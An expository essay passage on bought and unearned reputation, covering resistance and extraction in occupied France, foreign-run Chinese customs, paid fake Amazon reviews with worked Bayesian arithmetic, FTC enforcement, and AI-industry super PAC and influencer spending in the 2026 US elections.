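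An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose each zone has 100 communes, and communes with a major railway average 2.7 sabotage attacks while those without average 0.1, whoever governs them. If the German zone has 30 railway communes and the Vichy zone has 10, the German zone will average 0.88 attacks per commune and the Vichy zone 0.36. German rule would seem to have more than doubled resistance, although it had no effect.

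Kocher and Monteiro therefore compared railway communes only with each other. These are the average numbers of sabotage events per commune, based on Ferwerda and Miller's own counts.

| Distance from the line | Railway, German zone | Railway, Vichy zone | No railway, German zone | No railway, Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 3.41 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Within 10 km | 2.81 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
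| Within 20 km | 2.57 | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All communes in four departments | 1.81 | 2.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Railways make a very large difference in this table, but none of the gaps between the two zones is statistically significant. Armed attacks on Germans and their collaborators also clustered around railways, though less strongly.

The objection seems right about the original finding, but it does not prove that Vichy's rule had no effect. Only 31 railway communes lay within five kilometers of the line, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Both pairs of researchers also had to leave out communes the line crossed, including most of those nearest to it. Ferwerda and Miller replied in a 2015 working paper.

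A more basic limitation of the comparison is that French officials worked in both zones, so neither zone shows how much Germany could have extracted without French authority. German troops were also in both zones from November 1942, before most of the sabotage took place.

Later work supports part of Ferwerda and Miller's explanation. Monteiro and Kocher built a database from about 160,000 file cards that French historians had compiled on the occupation. Their preliminary finding is that both German repression and French resistance depended on how many political extremists lived in a place. Many historians have described the violence as partly a war among the French, in which the right used German protection to attack the left. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro 2018) argues that domestic political competition helped keep French nationalism from turning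 into wholesale resistance, since a right-wing Frenchman could detest the Germans and still think them useful against the Communists.

Germany tried more direct rule in parts of northern Italy, which it all but annexed while leaving neighboring areas to Italian Fascists. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) compares places on either side of that boundary. Persecution was harsher in the German zones, and after the war people there gave more support to radical opposition on both the left and the right.

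### As Germany's defeat came closer

Resistance grew quickly once Germany began to lose. Chemins de mémoire puts sabotage at about 60 acts a month in 1942, 136 in the first half of 1943, 513 in the second half, and 1,080 in early 1944. Kuran's theory would predict something like this.

German policy also contributed to the increase in sabotage, because obeying no longer kept a man safe if the state was about to send him to a German factory. In March 1943 a crowd in the southeastern town of Romans-sur-Isère piled obstacles on the tracks and stopped a train carrying conscripted workers to Germany. French gendarmes escorted one such train out of the town at walking pace because the authorities feared sabotage. British and Free French agents were also organizing much of the sabotage by then, so the increase does not reflect French opinion alone.

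The payments reached their highest share of output in 1943, the year of the German surrender at Stalingrad, even though resistance was rising. The 1944 figure looks much lower because it compares about eight months of payments with a full year of output. If output was spread evenly over the year, the Germans were still taking about 42% of output in the months before they lost most of France. Liberman attributed the fall in output during the occupation to shortages of raw materials, not to resistance.

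So a large increase in sabotage did not stop the Germans from collecting money. Allied armies did that in the summer of 1944.

### Whether it could have lasted

Liberman wrote that if the German army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not intervened, "occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis today".

The first of those conditions, the loyalty of the soldiers, is Hume's. The international relations scholar Alex Danchev objected to the second in *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), his review of the book for Times Higher Education. He argued that Liberman counted only the costs and benefits inside the conquered country. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, Japan's expansion led to war with the United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race. Liberman had acknowledged all of this. They differed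 over whether conquest "pays" if the conquered obey but the neighbors then destroy the conqueror.

Four years of war are also a poor guide to what an occupier can take permanently. Germany could take half of French output in 1943 partly because people ate less and industry used up what it already had, and neither could have continued for decades. Liberman distinguished mobilizing a conquered society intensively for a short time from "farming" it for a long time, which would presumably mean taking less each year.

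The Soviet bloc is better evidence of how long rule without acceptance can last. Communist governments that depended on Soviet troops ruled Eastern Europe for more than forty years, about twice as long as William the Conqueror ruled England. They fell within months in 1989, after Moscow made clear that it would not send its army to save them. On this evidence, such rule can last for a generation or two, but its survival depends on the army behind it.

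French cooperation also depended partly on who the French expected to win. Their leaders cooperated most eagerly when they thought Germany had won, and sabotage increased sharply when it was losing. If Germany had defeated Britain and the Soviet Union, it would probably have faced less resistance in France, though the French would not necessarily have liked its rule any better. That lower resistance supports Liberman's argument.

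### Whether foreigners can earn acceptance

In *Alien Rule*, the sociologist Hechter (2013) argues that foreign rule can become legitimate to the degree that it is effective and fair. He calls rule effective when people have access to a growing economy and to plenty of public services suited to their culture. He calls it fair when the rulers follow just procedures, as when a court treats a local merchant and a foreign one alike. He applies the theory to colonies, military occupations, company mergers and even stepfamilies.

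German rule in France failed on both counts, so its unpopularity is not evidence against his view. But it does show why a conqueror might not want to follow his advice. The Germans wanted France's output, and a ruler who takes half of what a country produces cannot also give its people a growing economy.

One of Hechter's cases is China, where foreigners ran the Chinese Maritime Customs Service from the 1850s until the Communist victory in 1949. In *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, the historian says it delivered 30% to 50% of the central government's revenue. It also built lighthouses along the whole coast, managed harbors and provided quarantine services. Its senior staff came from all over the world, and even hostile Chinese historians praise its lack of corruption.

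The Service had as good a chance as any foreign administration of earning legitimacy by Hechter's route. But it was legally part of the Chinese state and took orders from Chinese superiors, so merchants who paid their duties may have been accepting China's right to tax them, whoever collected the money. Like the Germans in France, the foreign staff relied on the local state's authority, though on far better terms for China than the Germans offered France.

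The Service also worked for foreign creditors, using customs revenue to repay China's foreign loans and the Boxer indemnity, a huge sum that foreign powers had imposed on China in 1901 after crushing an uprising. In *Cosmopolitan collaboration and wartime collaborationism*, Chang and Kao (2024) argue that during the Japanese invasions of the 1930s, all sides tolerated the Service's staff because they all benefited from its management of trade and debts. Hume would have called this opinion of interest, which is different from a belief that foreigners had a right to the job.

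Chang and Kao describe Fukumoto Jinzaburo, the Japanese customs commissioner at the Manchurian port of Dairen. In 1932 Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria called Manchukuo, which threatened to take over the custom houses there. Fukumoto secretly passed information to the Service's British head, Frederick Maze, at some risk to himself. He also helped negotiate a compromise under which Manchukuo would keep the custom houses but pay its share of China's foreign debts. Maze trusted him completely, but the Chinese government did not, and it could not accept the compromise without seeming to recognize Manchukuo. After 27 years in the Service, Fukumoto left and joined Manchukuo's customs, and China lost the revenue.

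War with Japan was an unusually hard test of trust in a Japanese official, but the Service's reputation did not recover with peace. Although Van de Ven thinks the Service helped hold China together at critical moments, he reports that people in China still see it as foreign and as part of a history of imperialist victimization. Historians who hold that view can admit that the Service was honest without admitting that foreigners should have run it.

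## Fake reviews on Amazon: when reputation can be bought

On Amazon, the seller of an ordinary humidifier can get a good reputation within weeks by paying strangers for five-star reviews, whereas the Chinese Maritime Customs Service earned its reputation for honesty over decades. Because the reviews have a price and Amazon publishes sales ranks, researchers can measure what the money buys far more precisely than they can for money spent on a coronation.

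Most earlier researchers had inferred fraud from suspicious patterns in the reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), the marketing researchers He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio instead found about 1,500 products whose sellers were openly recruiting fake reviewers, and followed what happened to each one.

### How sellers bought reviews

The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023), a dissertation that includes the final version of the study, describes about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Facebook kept deleting the groups, but new ones soon replaced them. Middlemen also advertised for reviewers. In interviews for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021),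 75% of reviewers said they had first come across the trade through targeted ads on Facebook.

A reviewer who answered a seller's request bought the product on Amazon with her own money. To avoid Amazon's attention, the seller gave her search terms and a photo instead of a link. After she posted a five-star review, he refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted long reviews with photos, from Americans who had reviewed things before. Amazon labeled the reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewers had bought the products, though many had never opened the box.

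From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked requests for reviews as randomly as they could, found the products on Amazon, and recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting reviewers. Few of the products were new or badly rated, and almost none came from a well-known brand. Their average rating was already 4.4 stars, slightly higher than their competitors', though earlier purchases of reviews may have raised it.

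Most of the cost of a fake review is the product itself. Suppose a gadget sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. After refunding the reviewer, the seller has lost the $15 gadget and about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission, or about $19.40 in total. He earns $8 on each ordinary sale, so he recovers the cost of the review if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. In general, he needs (1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08) extra sales, where m is his profit margin before commission, as a share of the price.

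A better gadget that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make would need 8.1 extra sales, so fake reviews are a better investment for sellers of cheaply made goods priced the same as good ones. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and repeat customers, who would favor the better gadget.

### What the reviews did for sales

Ratings and sales both rose when the buying started, and fell after it stopped.

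| Measure | After buying began | After buying stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | Rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then faded within two to four weeks | Fell below its level before the purchases |
| New reviews per week | Roughly doubled | Fell |
| Units sold per week | Rose from about 16 to 20 | Fell |
| Position in Amazon's search results | Improved | Stayed better for at least two months |

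These changes could have had other causes, since many sellers cut their prices or advertised more at the same time. To get around this, he and his colleagues used an unusual event in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual, and without its normal delay. The sellers of 78 products had started recruiting at about that time, so they had tried to buy reviews but saw little or no increase in them. Of these products, 48 had close matches, and the researchers compared them with 987 others whose sellers had recruited at different times.

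Amazon gives its best-selling product a sales rank of 1, so a lower number is better. Fake reviews reduced a product's rank number by 31% relative to the unlucky products. On these estimates, a product ranked 10,000th would have slipped to about 12,200th without the reviews and climbed to about 8,400th with them. Purchases by the paid reviewers probably don't explain the gap, because the sellers of the unlucky products had recruited reviewers too.

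This is good evidence that fake reviews raise sales, though 48 products is a small group and the deletions coincided with the start of the pandemic. The researchers accounted for weekly changes that affected every product equally, but not for the possibility that the pandemic affected some products more than others.

The reviews might still have been harmless. In 2006 the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed that under some conditions the sellers with the best products would buy the most fake praise because, as with advertising, they would gain most from persuading people to try them. If that were happening on Amazon, buyers should have been satisfied and the products should have kept their high ratings.

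The share of one-star reviews rose by 70% compared with the period before sellers bought fake reviews. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the buying began, more than a fifth of the reviews were one-star two months after it ended. A draft of the study, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), also compared the wording of one-star reviews from before and after the buying. The later reviews more often used words such as "broke" and "waste money", while the earlier ones tended to mention particular features, such as a milk frother. Software could tell the two groups apart 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the difference was real but modest.

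Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products in the study, compared with 23% on other products. The deletions took more than 100 days on average, but half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers had usually made their extra sales before the reviews disappeared. Amazon also left the products high in its search results, although demoting them might have made the scheme unprofitable.

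These sellers bought a reputation that lasted a few weeks. If the products had been good, the extra customers might have written honest positive reviews and kept sales up without further payment.

### The arithmetic of paid praise

A calculation shows how much a favorable review should change a reader's mind. Suppose half of all gadgets are good and paid reviewers praise every gadget. Honest reviewers praise a good gadget 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, because tastes differ and some people get a faulty unit.

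Let s be the share of reviewers who take payment. A good gadget gets praise with probability s + 0.8(1 − s), and a bad one with probability s + 0.2(1 − s). Good and bad gadgets are equally common, so after one favorable review the probability that the gadget is good is the first of these figures divided by the sum of both:

(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.8(1 − s) + s + 0.2(1 − s)) = (0.8 + 0.2s) / (1 + s)

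If no reviewer takes payment, one favorable review raises the reader's belief that the product is good from 0.5 to 0.8. If half do, her belief rises only to 0.6, and if all do, it stays at 0.5. An unfavorable review lowers it to 0.2 however many reviewers take payment, as long as some are honest, because only honest reviewers criticize. Greif and Rubin made the similar point that when a ruler controls a church, people learn little from its praise and a great deal from its condemnation.

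Readers have to guess s, and a seller's profit depends on how well they guess. The table shows how likely a reader thinks a gadget is to be good, averaged over the reviews she might see.

| Gadget | No paid reviewers, and readers know it | Half paid, but readers assume none are | Half paid, and readers know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bad | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

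For example, a bad gadget gets praise 60% of the time if half its reviewers are paid to praise it. A trusting reader puts the probability that the gadget is good at 0.8 after praise and 0.2 after criticism, so her average estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56.

Buying praise raises readers' average belief from 0.50 to 0.65 if they suspect nothing. Once they guess the share s correctly, the average returns to 0.50, and sellers as a group gain nothing from the money they spent. The average is (1 + s)/2 times the belief after praise, plus (1 − s)/2 times 0.2. The belief after praise falls as readers suspect more paid praise, so the average is above 0.50 only while they underestimate s.

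Sellers of bad gadgets still average 0.44, compared with 0.32 in an honest market, but their gain comes at the expense of sellers of good gadgets. If readers assume that half of all reviewers take payment, and a seller of good gadgets alone stops paying, his average drops from 0.56 to 0.52. Sellers may therefore keep buying praise long after it has stopped helping them as a group.

The increase in sales on Amazon suggests that shoppers underestimated how much of the praise was paid for. Amazon's search results could account for some of the increase, since the products moved up the page and more people saw them. But sales fell after sellers stopped buying reviews, even though the products kept their better positions, which suggests that ratings affected shoppers directly.

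### Buying a name someone else earned

Instead of buying praise one review at a time, someone can buy a business that customers already trust. *What's in a Name?* (Steven Tadelis, 1999) models this trade. In the model, a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past performance. Customers can't tell whether an owner is good or bad at the work until they have used the firm, and they don't see when an owner sells the name. For example, a patient might book a visit to Hill Street Dental without knowing that the dentist who made it popular has retired.

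Good names always find buyers under these conditions. Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good dentists buy them. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody would gain by changing what they do, given what everyone else is doing.

Suppose patients pay $80 for a visit to a dentist they are sure is good and $50 for a visit to an unknown one. If they thought only good dentists bought established names, an unknown dentist who bought one could charge an extra $30 a visit from the first day. A bad dentist would want the name too, because he could also charge the extra $30, at least until his fillings started to fail. A good dentist could keep charging it for longer, so he might outbid the bad one. But he has less need to buy a name, because he could also earn a good record under his own.

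In equilibrium, some buyers of established names are bad, and customers trust a name only as much as the mix of good and bad owners justifies. Bad work eventually damages the name. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) finds, in a follow-up model, that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure.

An owner close to retirement still has a reason to do good work if he can sell the business's name afterwards. Tadelis developed this idea in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2001), and found that letting customers see the sales could leave society worse off. Marvel and Ye were less favorable to the trade in names in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (2008). In their model, successful firms collect the full value of their reputations when they sell, but earn a smaller premium for good work while they are still in business.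 The trade leaves everyone in the model worse off if people value money now more than money later.

*Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) shows that a market for business names can survive even if customers see every sale. In its model, customers can keep trusting a name after seeing it sold, and competent firms can distinguish themselves by buying one. This could happen if, for example, the name of a dental practice is so expensive that only a dentist who expects to keep the patients can earn the price back. A patient who sees a newcomer pay that much has some reason to think he is good. A fake review costs about $19 whether or not the product works, so a reader who learns of the payment has much less reason to think the product is good.

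### When readers know who paid

An advertisement can count in a seller's favor even when everyone knows the seller paid for it. In economic models going back to 1970, makers of better products advertise more because they expect satisfied customers to come back or tell their friends. If a new restaurant pays for a listing clearly labeled as an ad, a diner who knows nothing else about the place might reason that the owner expects people to like the food, since an ad that brings in each customer only once may not pay for itself.

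Disclosing a payment should do more harm to praise that pretends to be a stranger's opinion than to an ad, which doesn't. Suppose a blogger raves about a restaurant, and a reader then learns that the owner paid him on condition that he praise it. In the earlier arithmetic, her belief that the restaurant is good goes back to 0.5, because he would have praised a bad restaurant too. If she learns only that the owner paid him, she has to guess whether he was free to criticize.

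Disclosure can also make unpaid reviews more credible. If every paid review carried a label, a reader could ignore those and treat the rest as honest. In the earlier arithmetic, a favorable review without a label would then raise her belief to 0.8 again. In laboratory experiments cited by He and colleagues, Uttara Ananthakrishnan and two coauthors found that people could trust a review site more if it flagged fake reviews and left them up. Amazon has itself run programs that gave free products to reviewers, who disclosed the gift and could write whatever they wanted, so their reviews could still be informative.

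The effect of disclosure may also depend on how much the reader could lose. Someone who trusts a labeled ad for a restaurant risks one bad dinner, but the same person might be much warier of a surgeon or a political candidate who had paid for praise.

### The US review rule and AI-written reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule bans buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, according to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The rule also covers undisclosed reviews by a company's own managers and staff, supposedly independent review sites that a company controls, some ways of suppressing criticism, and fake followers. The maximum penalty is $53,088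 per violation.

In theory that is a powerful deterrent. If a fake review brings a seller $10 in profit, even a 1 in 5,000 chance of paying the full penalty should deter the seller. But the actual chance may be lower. Of the sellers that He and colleagues could trace through US trademark records, 84% were in China, where an American regulator would find it hard to collect.

The FTC was also slow to start. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that for more than a year, the only significant known activity was warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that was supposed to make children taller. It alleged that they offered customers incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium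 Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them.

A company can also improve its reputation by hiding criticism. In 2022, in its first case of this kind, the FTC alleged that the clothing retailer Fashion Nova had kept reviews of fewer than four stars off its website. Hiding criticism can mislead readers more than buying praise does, because unfavorable reviews stay informative even when praise is for sale. If a shop hides all of them, good and bad products both show only praise.

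In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations, including that it suppressed negative reviews. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the case also covered shipping times and the origin of Shein's cotton, so the sum is a poor measure of what hiding reviews costs a company.

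AI can write a convincing review for almost nothing, but writing was never the main expense on Amazon. A seller who wants the "Verified Purchase" label still needs somebody to buy the product, so AI would take little off the $19.40. AI makes more difference on sites where anyone with an account can post, such as many restaurant guides. Cheap text could quickly raise the share of fake praise there, and honest restaurants would suffer as readers noticed. *Combat AI With AI* (2023), a paper on machine-generated restaurant reviews, cites earlier research showing that fake reviews make people distrustful of online reviews in general and less inclined to buy.

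## AI company money in the 2026 US elections

Donors in US elections can pay outside groups to praise or attack candidates, and in 2026 AI executives, investors and companies did this on a larger scale than they ever had before. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

That money could have done at least four things: won votes for a candidate, gotten a donor access to officials, scared politicians into silence about AI, or improved the public's opinion of the industry. Donors can get one of these results without the others. For example, a senator might return a donor's calls even if her voters dislike him.

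### The two networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can take unlimited donations from people, companies and unions (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). It can spend the money on ads for or against a candidate, so long as it acts independently of the campaigns, and it reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the public sees the nonprofit's name but not its donors' names.

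Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders have given it $125 million in total. It passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

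Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Its main organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that funds one super PAC for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and another for Republicans (Defending Our Values). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) covers a second $20 million gift in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

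Both companies distance themselves somewhat from the campaigning. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman donates as an individual, and that no outside group speaks for it. The newsletter Obsolete replies that congressional offices routinely assume Leading the Future's wishes are OpenAI's. It also cites reporting that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, though Lehane says he isn't involved in running it.

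Anthropic, by contrast, gives openly as a company but stipulated that nobody could use its money on elections, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The restriction may make little practical difference, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

Most of those other donors are unknown. When Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) was published at the end of June, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so about three-quarters of the money came from others. A voter could find out more about who paid for Leading the Future than about who paid for its rival. But Leading the Future has its own nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name donors either. It also sent more than $30 million through newly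 created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The ads often had nothing to do with AI. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future had funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also praised or criticized President Trump depending on which voters they were addressing. None of these ads mentioned AI. They appealed to voters' existing loyalties, which might win a seat but would probably not improve anyone's opinion of the industry.

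### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner is very likely to go to Congress. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, for a total of about $18 million. Groups favoring AI safety spent $19 million supporting Bores, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. About $15 million of that came from Public First.

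Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, a critic of Leading the Future, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks made Bores famous. He points out that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and says the backlash almost won him a seat in Congress. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

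Bores rose in the polls while he was being attacked, but over the same months he campaigned, reporters became interested in him, and his allies spent more than twice as much as his attackers. A little-known candidate with $19 million of friendly advertising would probably have risen even without the attacks.

The attacks may not have caused his defeat, since Lasher was the favorite anyway. Lasher had the support of the governor, Bloomberg and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the race as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. When Axios asked the group about the result, though, its co-founder Josh Vlasto didn't claim credit. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat, but it may simply have seen little to celebrate in Lasher.

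One race isn't enough to tell whether attack ads helped or hurt their target. Suppose a candidate would have won 20% of the vote without any outside spending, but he wins 35%. The attacks might have caused a backlash that gained him 10 points, while friendly ads added another 5. Or the attacks might have lost him 5 points, while friendly ads added 20. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need polls from before and after each burst of advertising, or a number of similar candidates, only some of whom were attacked.

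Lasher, who is likely to enter Congress, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on building data centers. Leading the Future spent $8 million, yet his views on AI are close to those of the man it opposed. Public First's candidate lost, but the result did little damage to its policy program. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

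### From the primaries to November

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, then became much more cautious. Sledge reported five days before the November 3 election that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million in the bank.

Sledge's explanation is that the donors had discovered how unpopular AI was. Primaries are also a better place to spend money, because fewer people vote in them and a safe district's primary usually decides who goes to Congress. A group that simply preferred primaries would have behaved in much the same way. But that preference doesn't explain as well why Leading the Future left so much money unspent while control of Congress was at stake.

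These are some of the closer races in which the AI networks took part, with Sataua's figures for spending over the whole cycle.

| Race | Candidate | Backed by | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers | $4.80 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | Defending Our Values (Public First) | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
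| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Think Big (Leading the Future) | $260,000 | Won |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | American Mission (Leading the Future) | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Defending Our Values (Public First) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

About 92% of the money in the table was spent on the losing side. In Florida the two networks opposed each other, and the network on the winning side spent less than a third as much as the other.

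The AI industry spent more to support Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over data centers, calling her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

But Republicans did badly in general, losing control of Congress to the Democrats, and other rich spenders did no better. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) lists the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who lost their own races, and Elon Musk, whose candidate lost in Texas. The AI networks' candidates might have lost just as badly without the AI groups' money.

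Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that Republicans lost seats because of AI itself. Newsweek had rated members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it went to press were boosters. But if boosters were about as common among the Republicans who kept their seats, being a booster made no difference, and Newsweek's ratings show that Republicans in Congress favor data centers much more than Democrats do.

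Local votes are better evidence because voters aren't choosing between parties. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The places that held these votes probably had more organized opposition than most, and people who worry about their water supply or electricity bills may not object to AI. Still, nearly all the measures went the same way, and the industry badly needs data centers.

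Win rates can also be misleading, because a group can raise its own by backing candidates who are certain to win. If it supports 90 certain winners and 10 candidates who lose, it can advertise a 90% success rate without having changed any result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future. A spokesman said that Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to backing losers.

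Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That money can't have changed many results, so the donors presumably had another aim.

### Influencers and a "grassroots" list

Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, tries to influence public opinion rather than elections. When the group launched, Axios reported that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by spring 2026 (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*).

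The group soon claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found, using Google and Meta's advertising data, that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads asking people to sign up, or about a dollar a name. The people on the list seem to be real, but it isn't clear how much they care, or whether they all knew what they were joining. One ad read "Congress must act now", which a reader could easily take as a call for more regulation.

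Collecting names through ads is normal in politics, but the word "grassroots" is misleading because it suggests that half a million people came forward on their own. Transformer also criticized Public First Action for presenting itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

Payments to influencers were harder to see. In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the dangers of Chinese AI. The public knows this because the agency made an offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers such deals, and she wrote about it for WIRED. Her first-hand account is strong evidence.

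A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, established less about who was paying. It comes from the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had posted links to articles that mostly favored the industry. The links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. Only one of the posts the investigation describes disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI.

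The tracking links are good evidence that someone paid for the posts, but they don't identify who. Several campaigns promoted Nvidia's interests, such as selling its chips to China, but a company can benefit from a campaign without having ordered it. Many of the articles also attacked OpenAI as "woke". A group funded by OpenAI's president would be unlikely to pay for that, so Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims.

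Earlier, Calvin had received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at Acutus, a news site that had criticized opponents of the AI industry. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through detection software, which classified only three as human writing. The site's code also contained tools for an "AI interviewer". Johnston makes a convincing case that the site was an automated operation presented as a newsroom.

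His link to Leading the Future was weaker at first, running through a public relations firm whose listed clients included the consulting company of one of the group's founders. Leading the Future then said that an outside vendor appeared to have used the site without the group's knowledge, and that it had dropped the vendor. That statement confirms a connection, but not that anyone at Leading the Future asked for the articles.

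Critics sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. Lorenz and Johnston also tied two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI, one mocking people who fear AI and another posing as such a person and posting violent images. The headline of The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presents the funding as fact, but the text makes the much weaker claim that the accounts are "tied to people connected to" the super PAC.

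Groups that warn about AI pay creators too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), all the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety. Both groups are separate from Public First. ControlAI speaks openly about its sponsorships, which makes them easier to judge than unlabeled ones, but viewers still have to ask whether the creator would have said the same thing without being paid.

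Secret payments, like paid reviews on Amazon, work only while the audience underestimates them, and honest speakers lose credibility once people catch on. The sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le concluded from an experiment on astroturfing, published as *Poisoning the Well*, that exposing a fake grassroots group damages trust in advocacy groups in general, including those that did nothing wrong. If that holds for AI, a residents' association that opposes a data center could lose some trust because of Build American AI's list. That might even benefit a sponsor whose opponents depend more on volunteers than it does.

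### Access, silence and good opinion

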